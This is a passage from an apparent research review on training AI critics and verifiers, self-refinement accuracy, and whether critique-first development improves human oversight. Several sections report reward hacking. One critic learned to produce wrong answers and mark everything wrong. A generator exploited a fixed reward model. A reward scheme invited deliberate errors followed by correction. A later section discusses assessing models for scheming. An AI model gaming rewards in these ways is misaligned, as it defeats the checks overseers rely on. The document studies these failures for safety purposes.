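The second row tests whether the model improved just because training made it think before answering. Thinking first explains 0.3 points of the 2.7-point gain on the other visual tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues think most of the rest comes from better perception. To choose between two descriptions of a picture, the model has to check them against the picture, and a model that looks more carefully will also give better answers. If so, judging and generation improved together because both depend on perception, which the judging task happened to train. A judging task that didn't train a shared skill like this might help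 generation less.

Training on preference labels improved the other visual tasks almost as much as training on such tasks did. It also raised the judging score by 6.1 points, while training on visual tasks lowered it by 4.8. The 6.1-point rise was more than twice the gain on the other tasks, but points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, so this doesn't prove that judging improved more than generation. The results do show that some training data can improve generation while weakening judging.

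The link between judging and generation also weakened as training went on. Both improved for about the first 200 steps. Generation then peaked around step 350 and began to fall, while judging fluctuated. The researchers suggest overfitting as a possible cause. If they are right, training a judge past the point where it helps generation might only produce a judge that is good at one benchmark.

### Training both skills on the same questions

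Unlike these experiments, *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to compare critique training with generation training on the same questions, a set of about 16,000 competition mathematics problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model samples several answers to each question. The researchers call this a first-order rollout. In a second-order rollout, the model samples several critiques of one of those answers. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and a critique with the right verdict earned 0.7.

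For each question, they kept one right and one wrong answer to criticise, and dropped questions where all the answers were right or all were wrong. Without this balance, wrong answers dominated, and both skills improved less. All the models began with a short warm-up on 1,339 critiques by GPT-5, so the teacher can't explain the differences between the rows below. The figures are average accuracy at answering questions from five mathematics benchmarks:

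| Training after the warm-up | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 13.3% | 41.6% |
| Critique only | 13.3% | 21.7% | 48.3% |
| Generation only | 31.7% | 40.4% | 56.7% |
| Both | 33.9% | 43.2% | 59.3% |

Critique training alone improved the 7B model by 6.7 points, a little under half the 15.1 points it gained from generation training. The smaller models got between a quarter and a third of the gain from generation training. Rewarding verdicts therefore improves generation, but training directly for generation improves it much more. This result is better for critique-first development than a single comparison with an untrained model would suggest.

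The results for critique are less encouraging. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers, the 7B model gave correct verdicts 73.8% of the time after critique training alone and 78.6% after training on both skills. Practice in solving problems seems to have made it a better judge, as one would expect if judges often check an answer by working out their own. If so, a developer who delayed generation training would also lose some critique ability. But some of the gap may come from the training data, because the model trained on both skills criticised its own fresh answers, while the critique-only model criticised answers from a fixed collection.

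Training used a fixed collection of answers because, when the critique-only model judged its own answers, it appeared to learn to write wrong answers and label everything wrong, which earned the full reward for critique. Sharing weights can therefore damage generation as well as improve it. When right answers also earned a reward, this strategy no longer had an advantage, and fresh answers worked better than fixed ones.

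Training both skills together scored 2.2 to 2.8 points higher than training generation alone, but some of that gain may come from extra computation. Yang and colleagues used the same questions for both methods, but joint training also included writing critiques and learning from them, and it took longer to converge. They acknowledge that its better performance requires more computation. With the same amount of computation, training generation alone on more answers might close some of the gap.

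### Using a critic's verdicts as a reward

A separate critic can improve a generator without sharing any weights with it. This is most useful where no simple automatic check exists. For example, an answer key is enough to check the final number in a mathematics problem, but not whether a proof is sound.

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to look for flaws in proofs, then used it as a reward to train a prover. The system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. It used a lot of computation while answering the Putnam problems, so we can't tell from competition results alone how much the verifier's reward contributed.

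A verifier that learns only from whether its verdict was right can reject a bad proof for an invented reason and still be rewarded. A prover trained to satisfy it would learn to avoid problems that don't exist. The researchers added "meta-verification", a second check on whether the reported problems are real, and say that it greatly reduced the number of invented ones. They also rewarded the prover for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. Training alternated between improving verification and using it to improve generation. Critique improved generation through these rewards, and the final model can both write proofs and criticise them.

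*RLAC* (2025) instead trains the critic and generator as opponents. The method is meant for tasks with too many requirements to check one by one. A biography may contain thirty factual claims, and a program has to handle more possible inputs than anyone could test. The critic names one likely flaw in the output, such as a false date or an input that will make the program fail, and an external validator checks only that. If the flaw is real, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the scores are reversed.

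The idea has a simple mathematical basis. Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a satisfies requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. The output satisfies every requirement exactly when the smallest of these values is 1. The generator therefore tries to maximise R while the critic, by choosing c, tries to minimise it:

maximise over generators, minimise over critics: the average of R(a, c).

A perfect critic would always pick a requirement that the output fails, if there were one, so checking that one requirement would be enough even if there were thousands. A real critic misses flaws, but its errors do limited harm. If it finds the flaw in 40% of faulty programs, the other 60% get full marks. Correct programs always get full marks, because the validator rejects any false claim of a flaw. The reward is therefore noisy but still higher on average for correct programs.

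The researchers first tried this on short biographies, using Wikipedia to check facts. With eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training | Share of facts that were correct | Facts checked during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – |
| A fixed reward model scores the whole text | 72.3% | – |
| The validator checks every fact | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| The critic picks the facts to check | 88.9% | 77,000 |

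Using the critic to pick which facts to check eliminated over 80% of the checks. The higher accuracy is less impressive, because the test had only 50 subjects and the generator trained with a critic wrote slightly fewer correct facts per biography. On programming benchmarks, the same method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1% to 56.6%, compared with 55.9% for a method that ran about 40 times as many tests. In both cases, the critic helped mainly by reducing the amount of checking needed to supervise the generator.

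The method needs the validator. When random decisions replaced the validator's in a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, the generator ended up slightly less accurate than before training. Like the training of critics against a frozen generator, this method requires a separate check that a flaw is real, although it needs that check less often.

### Why a fixed verifier runs out of signal

Song and colleagues' experiments with repeated self-training give an idea of what would happen if a developer trained a good critic once and then used it to train a generator indefinitely. The generation–verification gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, and the models' answers became less diverse. Nothing in that training taught the models to verify better.

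The verifier from the earlier examples, which raised accuracy from 60% to 82%, shows why the gap closes. Suppose the generator learns to produce only answers like the ones the verifier accepted. The verifier would then accept all the new answers too, including the 18% that are wrong, because it can't detect their errors. Another round of training would therefore change nothing.

This would not happen if the verifier's mistakes were random. The verifier might then catch errors in the second round that it missed in the first, and accuracy would rise to 93%. The speed at which the gap closed suggests that much of the models' failure to notice their own errors is systematic.

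The loss of diversity is a separate problem, because selection only helps when the answers differ. In the earlier example with two answers, a perfect selector raised accuracy from 60% to 84%. If the generator is still right on 60% of the questions but gives the same answer each time it tries a question, even a perfect selector leaves accuracy at 60%. Reinforcement learning that compares answers within a group stops improving the generator for the same reason once every answer in the group gets the same reward.

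*RLAC* evaluates a frozen critic on programming problems. Over three rounds, the share of the critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. A critic that kept training stayed above 39% against a generator that was at least as good, so the frozen critic's share fell because it missed errors that could still be found, not just because the generator was making fewer errors. Its proposals had become small variations on earlier ones, which the generator had learned to pass without fixing its other bugs.

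Training the critic had a smaller effect on the generator. The generator solved 91.5% of HumanEval problems at the start, 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained critic. The last two scores differ by only two of the 164 problems. In the biographies, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5% against 81.7%), but the generator achieved this by writing less. It included about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with 22 when the critic kept training.

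A fixed reward can also make a generator worse. With four-sentence biographies, training Qwen3-8B against the fixed reward model lowered the share of correct facts from 69.6% to 65.4%. With eight-sentence biographies, the share rose, but by much less than with the other methods, even though the generator kept moving away from its starting point. The researchers regard this as evidence that the generator had learned to exploit the reward model.

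To keep a critic useful, developers have to keep training it on the generator's current mistakes, which someone or something must first identify. In *RLAC*, the validator identifies them. This is harder for proofs, because human experts would have to grade increasingly difficult work. Shao and colleagues propose to spend more computation on verification, use the results to label new proofs that are hard to verify, and train the verifier on those labels. Their stated aim is to maintain the generation–verification gap as the generator becomes stronger.

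Extra computation could produce better labels than the verifier gives in one attempt. As a hypothetical example, suppose the verifier finds the flaw in a certain proof 30% of the time. If its attempts are independent, at least one of 16 will find the flaw 99.7% of the time. However, if each attempt also has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, 16 attempts will produce at least one invented flaw 56% of the time. A second check that catches nine out of ten invented flaws lowers this to 8%, which is why meta-verification matters. Training on the resulting labels can then teach the verifier to find in one attempt flaws that used to take it 16.

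This can only work for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it never detects a certain kind of error, 16 attempts are no better than one, and the automatic labels will record the faulty proof as correct. Training on those labels would make the verifier more confident that such proofs are correct, and the prover would still be rewarded for writing them.

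## Do critiques improve answers through self-refinement?

A critique can also improve an answer without any training. In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary of a story's setting first placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

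Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned this into a general procedure:

1. The model answers the task.
2. The same model reads its answer and writes feedback, which should identify a particular passage and suggest a change.
3. The model rewrites the answer, with all its earlier versions and feedback in view.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback asks for no further change or the model reaches a limit, which was four rounds in their experiments.

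Self-refinement can fix a wrong first answer, but it can only leave a correct one unchanged or make it wrong.

### When revision pays

Suppose a share p of the first answers is right, and that revision breaks right answers at rate r and fixes wrong ones at rate f. Accuracy after revision is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

This is higher than p only if

f/r > p/(1 − p).

Revision can lower accuracy even when it is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. Suppose it breaks 5% of right answers (r = 0.05) and fixes 15% of wrong ones (f = 0.15). If the model starts at 80% accuracy, then out of 100 answers, revision breaks four of the 80 right ones and fixes three of the 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 79%. If the model starts at 40%, revision breaks two and fixes nine, so accuracy rises to 47%.

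At these rates of fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones, revision breaks even at 75% accuracy. If the rates stayed the same, repeated revision would move accuracy towards 75% from either side. To improve through revision, a model that is already 90% accurate needs to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones, and at 95% the ratio has to exceed 19. The required ratio rises with accuracy, and the remaining errors of better generators also tend to be harder to detect.

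Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, derives the same relation and calls it a base-rate effect. Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science reasoning, fit this relation. When five models that don't reason at length tried to correct their own answers, they made 342 right answers wrong and fixed 233 wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions but only 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose.

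Both rates depend on the critic and on the reviser, the model that rewrites the answer. Suppose the critic objects to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. When the critic objects, the reviser spoils half of the right answers and fixes 30% of the wrong ones. This gives r = 0.05 and f = 0.15, as before. If the critic objected to only 5% of right answers, the loss at 80% accuracy would become a one-point gain. With the original critic, a reviser that fixed 60% of the wrong answers instead of 30% would produce a two-point gain.

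False objections seem to be a large part of the problem. In *MatSciBench*, when self-refinement turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model had first reported a nonexistent fault about 70% of the time.

### The dispute of 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. These are four of the results for GPT-4:

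| Task | First answer | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Writing a sentence that includes 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The 49-point difference between the scores in the first row overstates the improvement. The scores add up to 100 and appear to be the shares of direct comparisons that each version won. If so, the refined reply won about three quarters of the comparisons, which is impressive, but two equally good versions would score 50 each.

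The content of the feedback mattered on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. The differences were smaller when it rewrote programs to run faster, with scores of 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

Self-refinement barely improved answers to mathematics problems. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if all its objections had been justified, it would have caught less than a quarter of its errors. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model.

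Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that this outside information explained much of the success that other researchers had reported. Some earlier experiments had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with and without that help:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
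|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key sets r to zero, so accuracy can't fall. On a multiple-choice test, it can also make guessing look like self-correction. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed a different option in each round until it was right, it would have fixed half its errors and reached about 88%, less than two points below its actual score.

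The evidence that unaided revision does harm is stronger for some models than for others. Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. With its best prompt, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. But no model improved on any benchmark after two unaided rounds, and trying other prompts on two of the models didn't change that.

Huang and colleagues also questioned the gains on a task that asks for a sentence containing given concepts. They argued that the feedback prompt explained the requirements better than the original prompt did. When they made the original prompt clearer, the first answers scored 81.8, higher than any refined score in *Self-Refine*, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1. This objection is convincing for that task, but it doesn't show that the gains on conversation or program speed had the same cause.

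Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding an error separately from fixing it. Models generally struggled to find even unambiguous mistakes in a chain of reasoning. But when the researchers told the models where the mistake was, performance rose on all five reasoning tasks. This suggests that poor critique limited revision. Telling a model where a mistake is also tells it that there is one, though, so the models had less opportunity to spoil correct reasoning.

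*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had difficulty locating the error in a student's work even when given a reference solution. This suggests that not knowing the right answer is not the only reason models miss errors.

### A critique or just another attempt?

A revised answer may be better simply because the model had another try. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared critique-based revision with direct revision, in which the model rewrites its answer without a critique. Both kinds of revision improved summaries written by larger models but did little or nothing for those written by small models.

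Revision with a critique seemed to beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful, which takes extra computation. Making eight direct revisions and keeping the one the model rated best possibly worked even better. The measurements were noisy, but they give no clear reason to use a fixed amount of computation on critiques rather than direct revisions if the only aim is a better answer.

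Saunders and colleagues also kept the original summary whenever the model's own discriminator rated it higher than the revision. When they accepted every revision instead, small models did exceptionally badly. So part of the success of refinement came from rejecting revisions that the discriminator rated worse.

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On school mathematics, debate using nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

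Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, asked which part of the loop most needs a large model. They gave the three roles to separate models from the Qwen3 family, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They varied the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at 32 billion. The middle columns show the difference between the best and worst scores, in each task's own units:

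| Task | Varying the generator | Varying the critic | Varying the reviser | Gain from adding the smallest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Making programs faster | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Filling a gap in a story | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 to 4.0 |

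The critic's size mattered least on every task, and the reviser's mattered most. With Google's Gemma 3 models, the critic's size again mattered least on every task, but the generator's size mattered more than the reviser's on three of the five. Even the smallest critic led to better final answers than direct revision did. This is stronger evidence that critiques help than Saunders and colleagues found, although the loop with a critic still used one more model call than the loop without one.

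Larger critics seem to have added so little for two reasons. First, their critiques weren't much more reliable. When the researchers graded samples by hand, 64% of the smallest critic's comments on logic puzzles and 70% of the largest critic's contained no misleading advice. Second, the reviser did not always act on the additional errors that the larger critic found. In one plan, both the small and large critics noticed that a meeting with Ronald was too short, but only the large critic noticed that a meeting with Nancy fell outside the hours when she was free. Across the tasks, such extra findings improved the final answers only modestly.

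A supervisor would care about the meeting with Nancy even if the reviser ignored it, so better critiques can help a person without raising the scores after revision. The experiments also used fairly easy puzzles and limited every response to 700 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room for the long reasoning that finding difficult errors seems to require. Larger critics might have a clearer advantage on harder tasks.

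A weak reviser can make an answer worse even when the critique is good. In 12 of the 30 combinations in which Yang and colleagues varied the Qwen3 reviser, the final answers were worse than the first ones. They also examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made a good answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique wasn't misleading, but the reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to follow it. In the other nine, the smallest reviser followed bad advice that the largest one ignored.

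### Rewarding repairs but not damage

Training can target r and f directly. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to answer science questions twice. Between the two answers, the model receives a standard message that challenges the first answer, asks for a check or expresses approval. The message contains no information about the question, so the model has to find any error itself. The reward depends on both answers:

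| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

An ordinary reward for the final answer would treat the first two rows alike and the last two alike. Under *ReCrit*, changing a right first answer to a wrong one lowers the reward by 1.6, and correcting a wrong first answer raises it by 1.1. On a question with two options, the model should therefore keep its first answer if that answer is at least 41% likely to be right, rather than the usual 50%.

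After training, average accuracy on the second answer rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. Part of this gain comes from an additional model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks a final answer. The table shows its effect separately for the larger model. The rates are calculated from averages over three benchmarks.

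| Training | Right answers broken (r) | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 5.1% | 46% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 8.3% | 7.1% | 46% |
| *ReCrit*, without the additional model | 3.6% | 15.2% | 81% |
| *ReCrit*, with the additional model | 9.8% | 25.4% | 72% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answers more often, but it broke as many correct answers as it fixed wrong ones. Only *ReCrit* tripled the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers and also made it break fewer correct ones, which is good evidence that training can teach a model when to leave an answer alone. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also supports the distinction between correcting often and correcting well. In its mathematics experiments, some methods that produced very frequent self-correction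 still scored worse than methods that produced less.

The reward is higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by training mainly on the second answer. The larger model's first answers did not get worse, but the smaller model's accuracy on first answers fell by 0.4 to 3 points.

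Like several of the trained critics described earlier, *ReCrit* needs an answer key.

### Correction inside long reasoning

Reasoning models can criticise and revise their work before answering. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue.

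In one case, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model carried the mistake through its reasoning and wrongly concluded $20, then gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning any error. Three DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently like this on 55% to 78% of the altered school problems and openly corrected the mistake on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected its reasoning much more often, on 43% of the school problems and 82% of a harder set, and recovered silently on another 20% and 11%, respectively.

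Silent recovery might have occurred because the models had memorised the answers, or because they ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation with new, unpublished problems and the second by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. Silent recovery persisted in both tests.

They also compared the models' internal activity in runs with a silent recovery and in normal runs, and called the average difference a "critique vector". Adding this vector to the models' activity while the models checked other solutions raised the share of errors found in one benchmark by about five points, and subtracting it lowered the share. The vector therefore seems to be related to error detection, but adding it sometimes led models to reject correct work and produced only small gains on ordinary problems.

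Recovering from an inserted slip is probably easier than recovering from a real mistake. The researchers inserted slips into problems the models could usually solve, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it finds difficult. Without inserted slips, the largest DeepSeek-R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in 5.5% of its runs on school mathematics, and it still gave the right answer in about one in eleven of those runs.

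Silent recovery also does little to help oversight, because a supervisor who reads the reasoning sees a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer, with no critique to explain the change.

### Have reasoning models overturned the 2023 finding?

Critiques sometimes improve answers through self-refinement. Some recent models correct their reasoning without outside information, both while they reason and in a separate second pass. But an unaided second pass still often lowers accuracy, especially when the first answers are good.

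Zhang tested 29 open models, including several trained to reason at length, on reading comprehension (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and inferring causes from correlations (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. This happened most often on BoolQ, where 20 of 28 models got worse. All five revision prompts that Zhang compared on BoolQ lowered average accuracy, and prompts that encouraged the model to change its answer lowered it more than a neutral prompt did.

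Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found more favourable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested five newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they report together as "Gemini Pro". Self-correction improved the models' average performance on every benchmark.

The break-even formula explains much of the disagreement. The table shows results from both studies, with r, f and the ratios calculated from the reported changes:

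| Model and task | Right at first | r | f | Actual f/r | Ratio needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K (Zhang) | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause (Zhang) | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 7.8 | 1.8 | +7.3 |
| Gemini Pro, multiple-choice reasoning (Stav and colleagues) | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.1 |
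| Gemini Pro, expert-level questions (Stav and colleagues) | 34.2% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 0.59 | 0.52 | +1.2 |

The reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed and broke answers at similar rates on both benchmarks. Revision slightly hurt its accuracy on GSM8K but helped on the other benchmark, mainly because its first answers were much better on GSM8K, which left fewer to fix and more to break. On the expert-level questions, Gemini Pro broke right answers at a higher rate than it fixed wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because most of its first answers were wrong, so the small gain is hardly evidence of reliable self-critique.

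Self-refinement helps most clearly on SAT problems, the general form of the 3-SAT problems described earlier. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 76% to 94% without any right answers becoming wrong. A model can check a proposed solution clause by clause, which gives it a sound basis for keeping an answer that passes. Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on reasoning tasks that two language models had rated as easier to verify, which fits the earlier evidence that the ease of judging depends on the task.

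Some of Zhang's largest gains may have little to do with critique. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, but 17% is suspiciously low for that model on grade-school math, so part of the gain may have come from the second pass fixing badly formatted or unfinished answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its token limit while still reasoning on about half of its first attempts at GSM8K. Zhang could check the underlying records for only two of the 82 combinations.

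The two studies have no data on the frontier models that followed Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They also leave Huang and colleagues' objection about computation unresolved, because they don't compare revision with a majority vote among several fresh answers that uses the same amount of computation.

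## Would developing critique first reduce risk?

The case for developing critique first depends mostly on people who read the critiques, because they may keep a bad piece of work out of use even when a reviser ignores the critique. Saunders and colleagues were confident in 2022 that improving critique relative to generation and discrimination "should directly translate into better-aligned models". People who see more flaws will reward fewer flawed answers, so a model that learns from their ratings is rewarded less for work that only looks good.

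Saunders and colleagues did not go on to train a model on such ratings. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues relied on the same argument but gave a reason it might fail. Critics can remove some human biases but add new ones, and if the new errors are consistent, training on them may make the generator worse. For example, if a critic always overstated the danger of printing error messages, judges might reward programs that fail without explanation.

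### The oversight gap

The other part of the case is that AI output is outgrowing human review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

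Automation can widen the gap between the oversight AI systems need and the oversight they get. They may need more because they produce more work, make more errors than people, or speed up progress so much that each decision has higher stakes. They may get less because companies employ fewer researchers, or because the remaining researchers no longer know the code well enough to see what is wrong with it. Automation can also narrow the gap, since it could free researchers' time for reviewing and AI agents leave detailed records of their work. Better critics would help too, but Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people actually carry out. For example, a company might have an excellent critic but not use it because it takes too long.

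Bodkin and colleagues give some evidence that the gap is widening. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while review comments per line had fallen. This is a crude measure, since cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, but the decline fits what staff at the companies describe.

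To see how much a critic would help, suppose AI agents propose 1,000 code changes a month, 50 of which contain a serious flaw. Reviewers have time to read 200 of the changes, chosen at random, and they notice 60% of the serious flaws in what they read. On average, they catch 6 flaws and 44 get through.

Now suppose the reviewers have a critic that flags 40% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones. They read the flagged changes first, and the critiques help them confirm 90% of the real flaws in those changes. They spend any remaining time on a random selection of the other changes.

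| Situation | Changes | Serious flaws | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 1,000 | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| Critic | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Critic, twice the output | 2,000 | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| Critic, twice the output, half the flaw rate | 2,000 | 50 | 17 | 33 |

The critic stops about a third of the flaws that used to get through, but a 40% rise in output would cancel the improvement. If output doubles, more flaws get through than before the critic was introduced, unless the code also becomes cleaner. So a critic that helps reviewers but also speeds up the generator could leave people worse off, even if it works as intended.

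Both gains can be measured by counting the serious flaws that get through, which gives the third condition for critique-first development the common unit it lacked. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track something similar, the share of AI-generated work that turns out to be defective at each level of oversight. They consider this one of their most laborious metrics to collect. It also leaves out flaws that nobody discovers, and a simple count treats all serious flaws as equally harmful.

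### Checking alignment research done by AI

Critics could matter most where AI systems do alignment research. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for directing the work of frontier AI systems towards safety. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he thinks automating this research is probably necessary, because human safety researchers are scarce and slow, and may run out of time if AI speeds up only capabilities research. But if nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, developers can neither train AI to do it nor rely on the results.

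Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some research by whether a number goes up. In ordinary science and mathematics, they can check ideas against experiments or proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about the argument, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

Critics have the least to add when a benchmark can measure whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct one known problem at a time, such as deception or flattery, and the success of each fix was measured on benchmarks chosen in advance. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because they could keep improving their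 scores, while each person had up to eight hours and only one attempt. It also can't show that the agents would do well on research that has no benchmark.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines that kind of research. It is by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. They focus on the overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden objective. They argue that AI-run research could produce an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong, even if none of the AI researchers is trying to deceive anyone.

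Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI also makes mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A critic would be very useful here, because a reviewer who would never have looked at the file name can confirm the problem immediately once the critic points it out.

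A critic will find it harder to help when each piece of research is sound but the pieces share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers that each report a different test. An honest model passes every test, while a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how models behave. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, and any model would pass every test if it were, then the chance that a model that passes all ten is scheming is about 17%.

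A critic that reads the papers one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. To be useful, it has to read them together and point out the shared assumption so that somebody can test it. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems, have no satisfactory way to combine this kind of correlated evidence.

Some arguments may also be too hard for people to judge even with a critic's help. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however well AI systems divided up the work and debated it for them. But he notes that the immediate task is to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating superhuman research.

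AI safety researchers can rely less than most scientists on later experience to expose their errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned model before anyone discovers the mistake.

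### Would developers build critics anyway?

If companies will build good critics for commercial reasons, extra effort from people worried about risk may change little. OpenAI's code reviewer shows how strong those reasons are. Carlsmith makes the same point about evaluation in general. He expects companies to work hard to reduce sycophancy and cheating on tests, because these problems also hinder capabilities research and many profitable uses of AI.

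He finds this only partly reassuring. If a coding error ruins a training run, the company loses money but can try again, while an error in a safety assessment may not allow a second attempt. Companies might also solve the evaluation problem only after building much more powerful systems, and methods that work for code or biology may not work for conceptual research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. Developers can ultimately measure its success by revenue or by chip and electricity production, while judgments about alignment depend on fallible people.

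*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that extra effort might bring the most obviously profitable AI applications forward by only weeks or months, but less profitable ones by many months or even years. Even a short head start could matter when AI is improving quickly, because a tool for reducing a risk could then arrive before the ability that creates the risk. People can also speed up a useful tool without others' agreement, whereas slowing down a dangerous one usually takes consensus.

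Forethought's list of useful applications includes fact-checking and automated safety research, which both depend on finding errors, though it does not single out critics. It recommends collecting specialised data, such as examples of identified mistakes, and building good ways to measure performance. Critic training has needed both. CriticGPT, for example, learned from bugs that contractors had inserted. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimate that without this training, OpenAI would have needed a much larger model to miss as few bugs.

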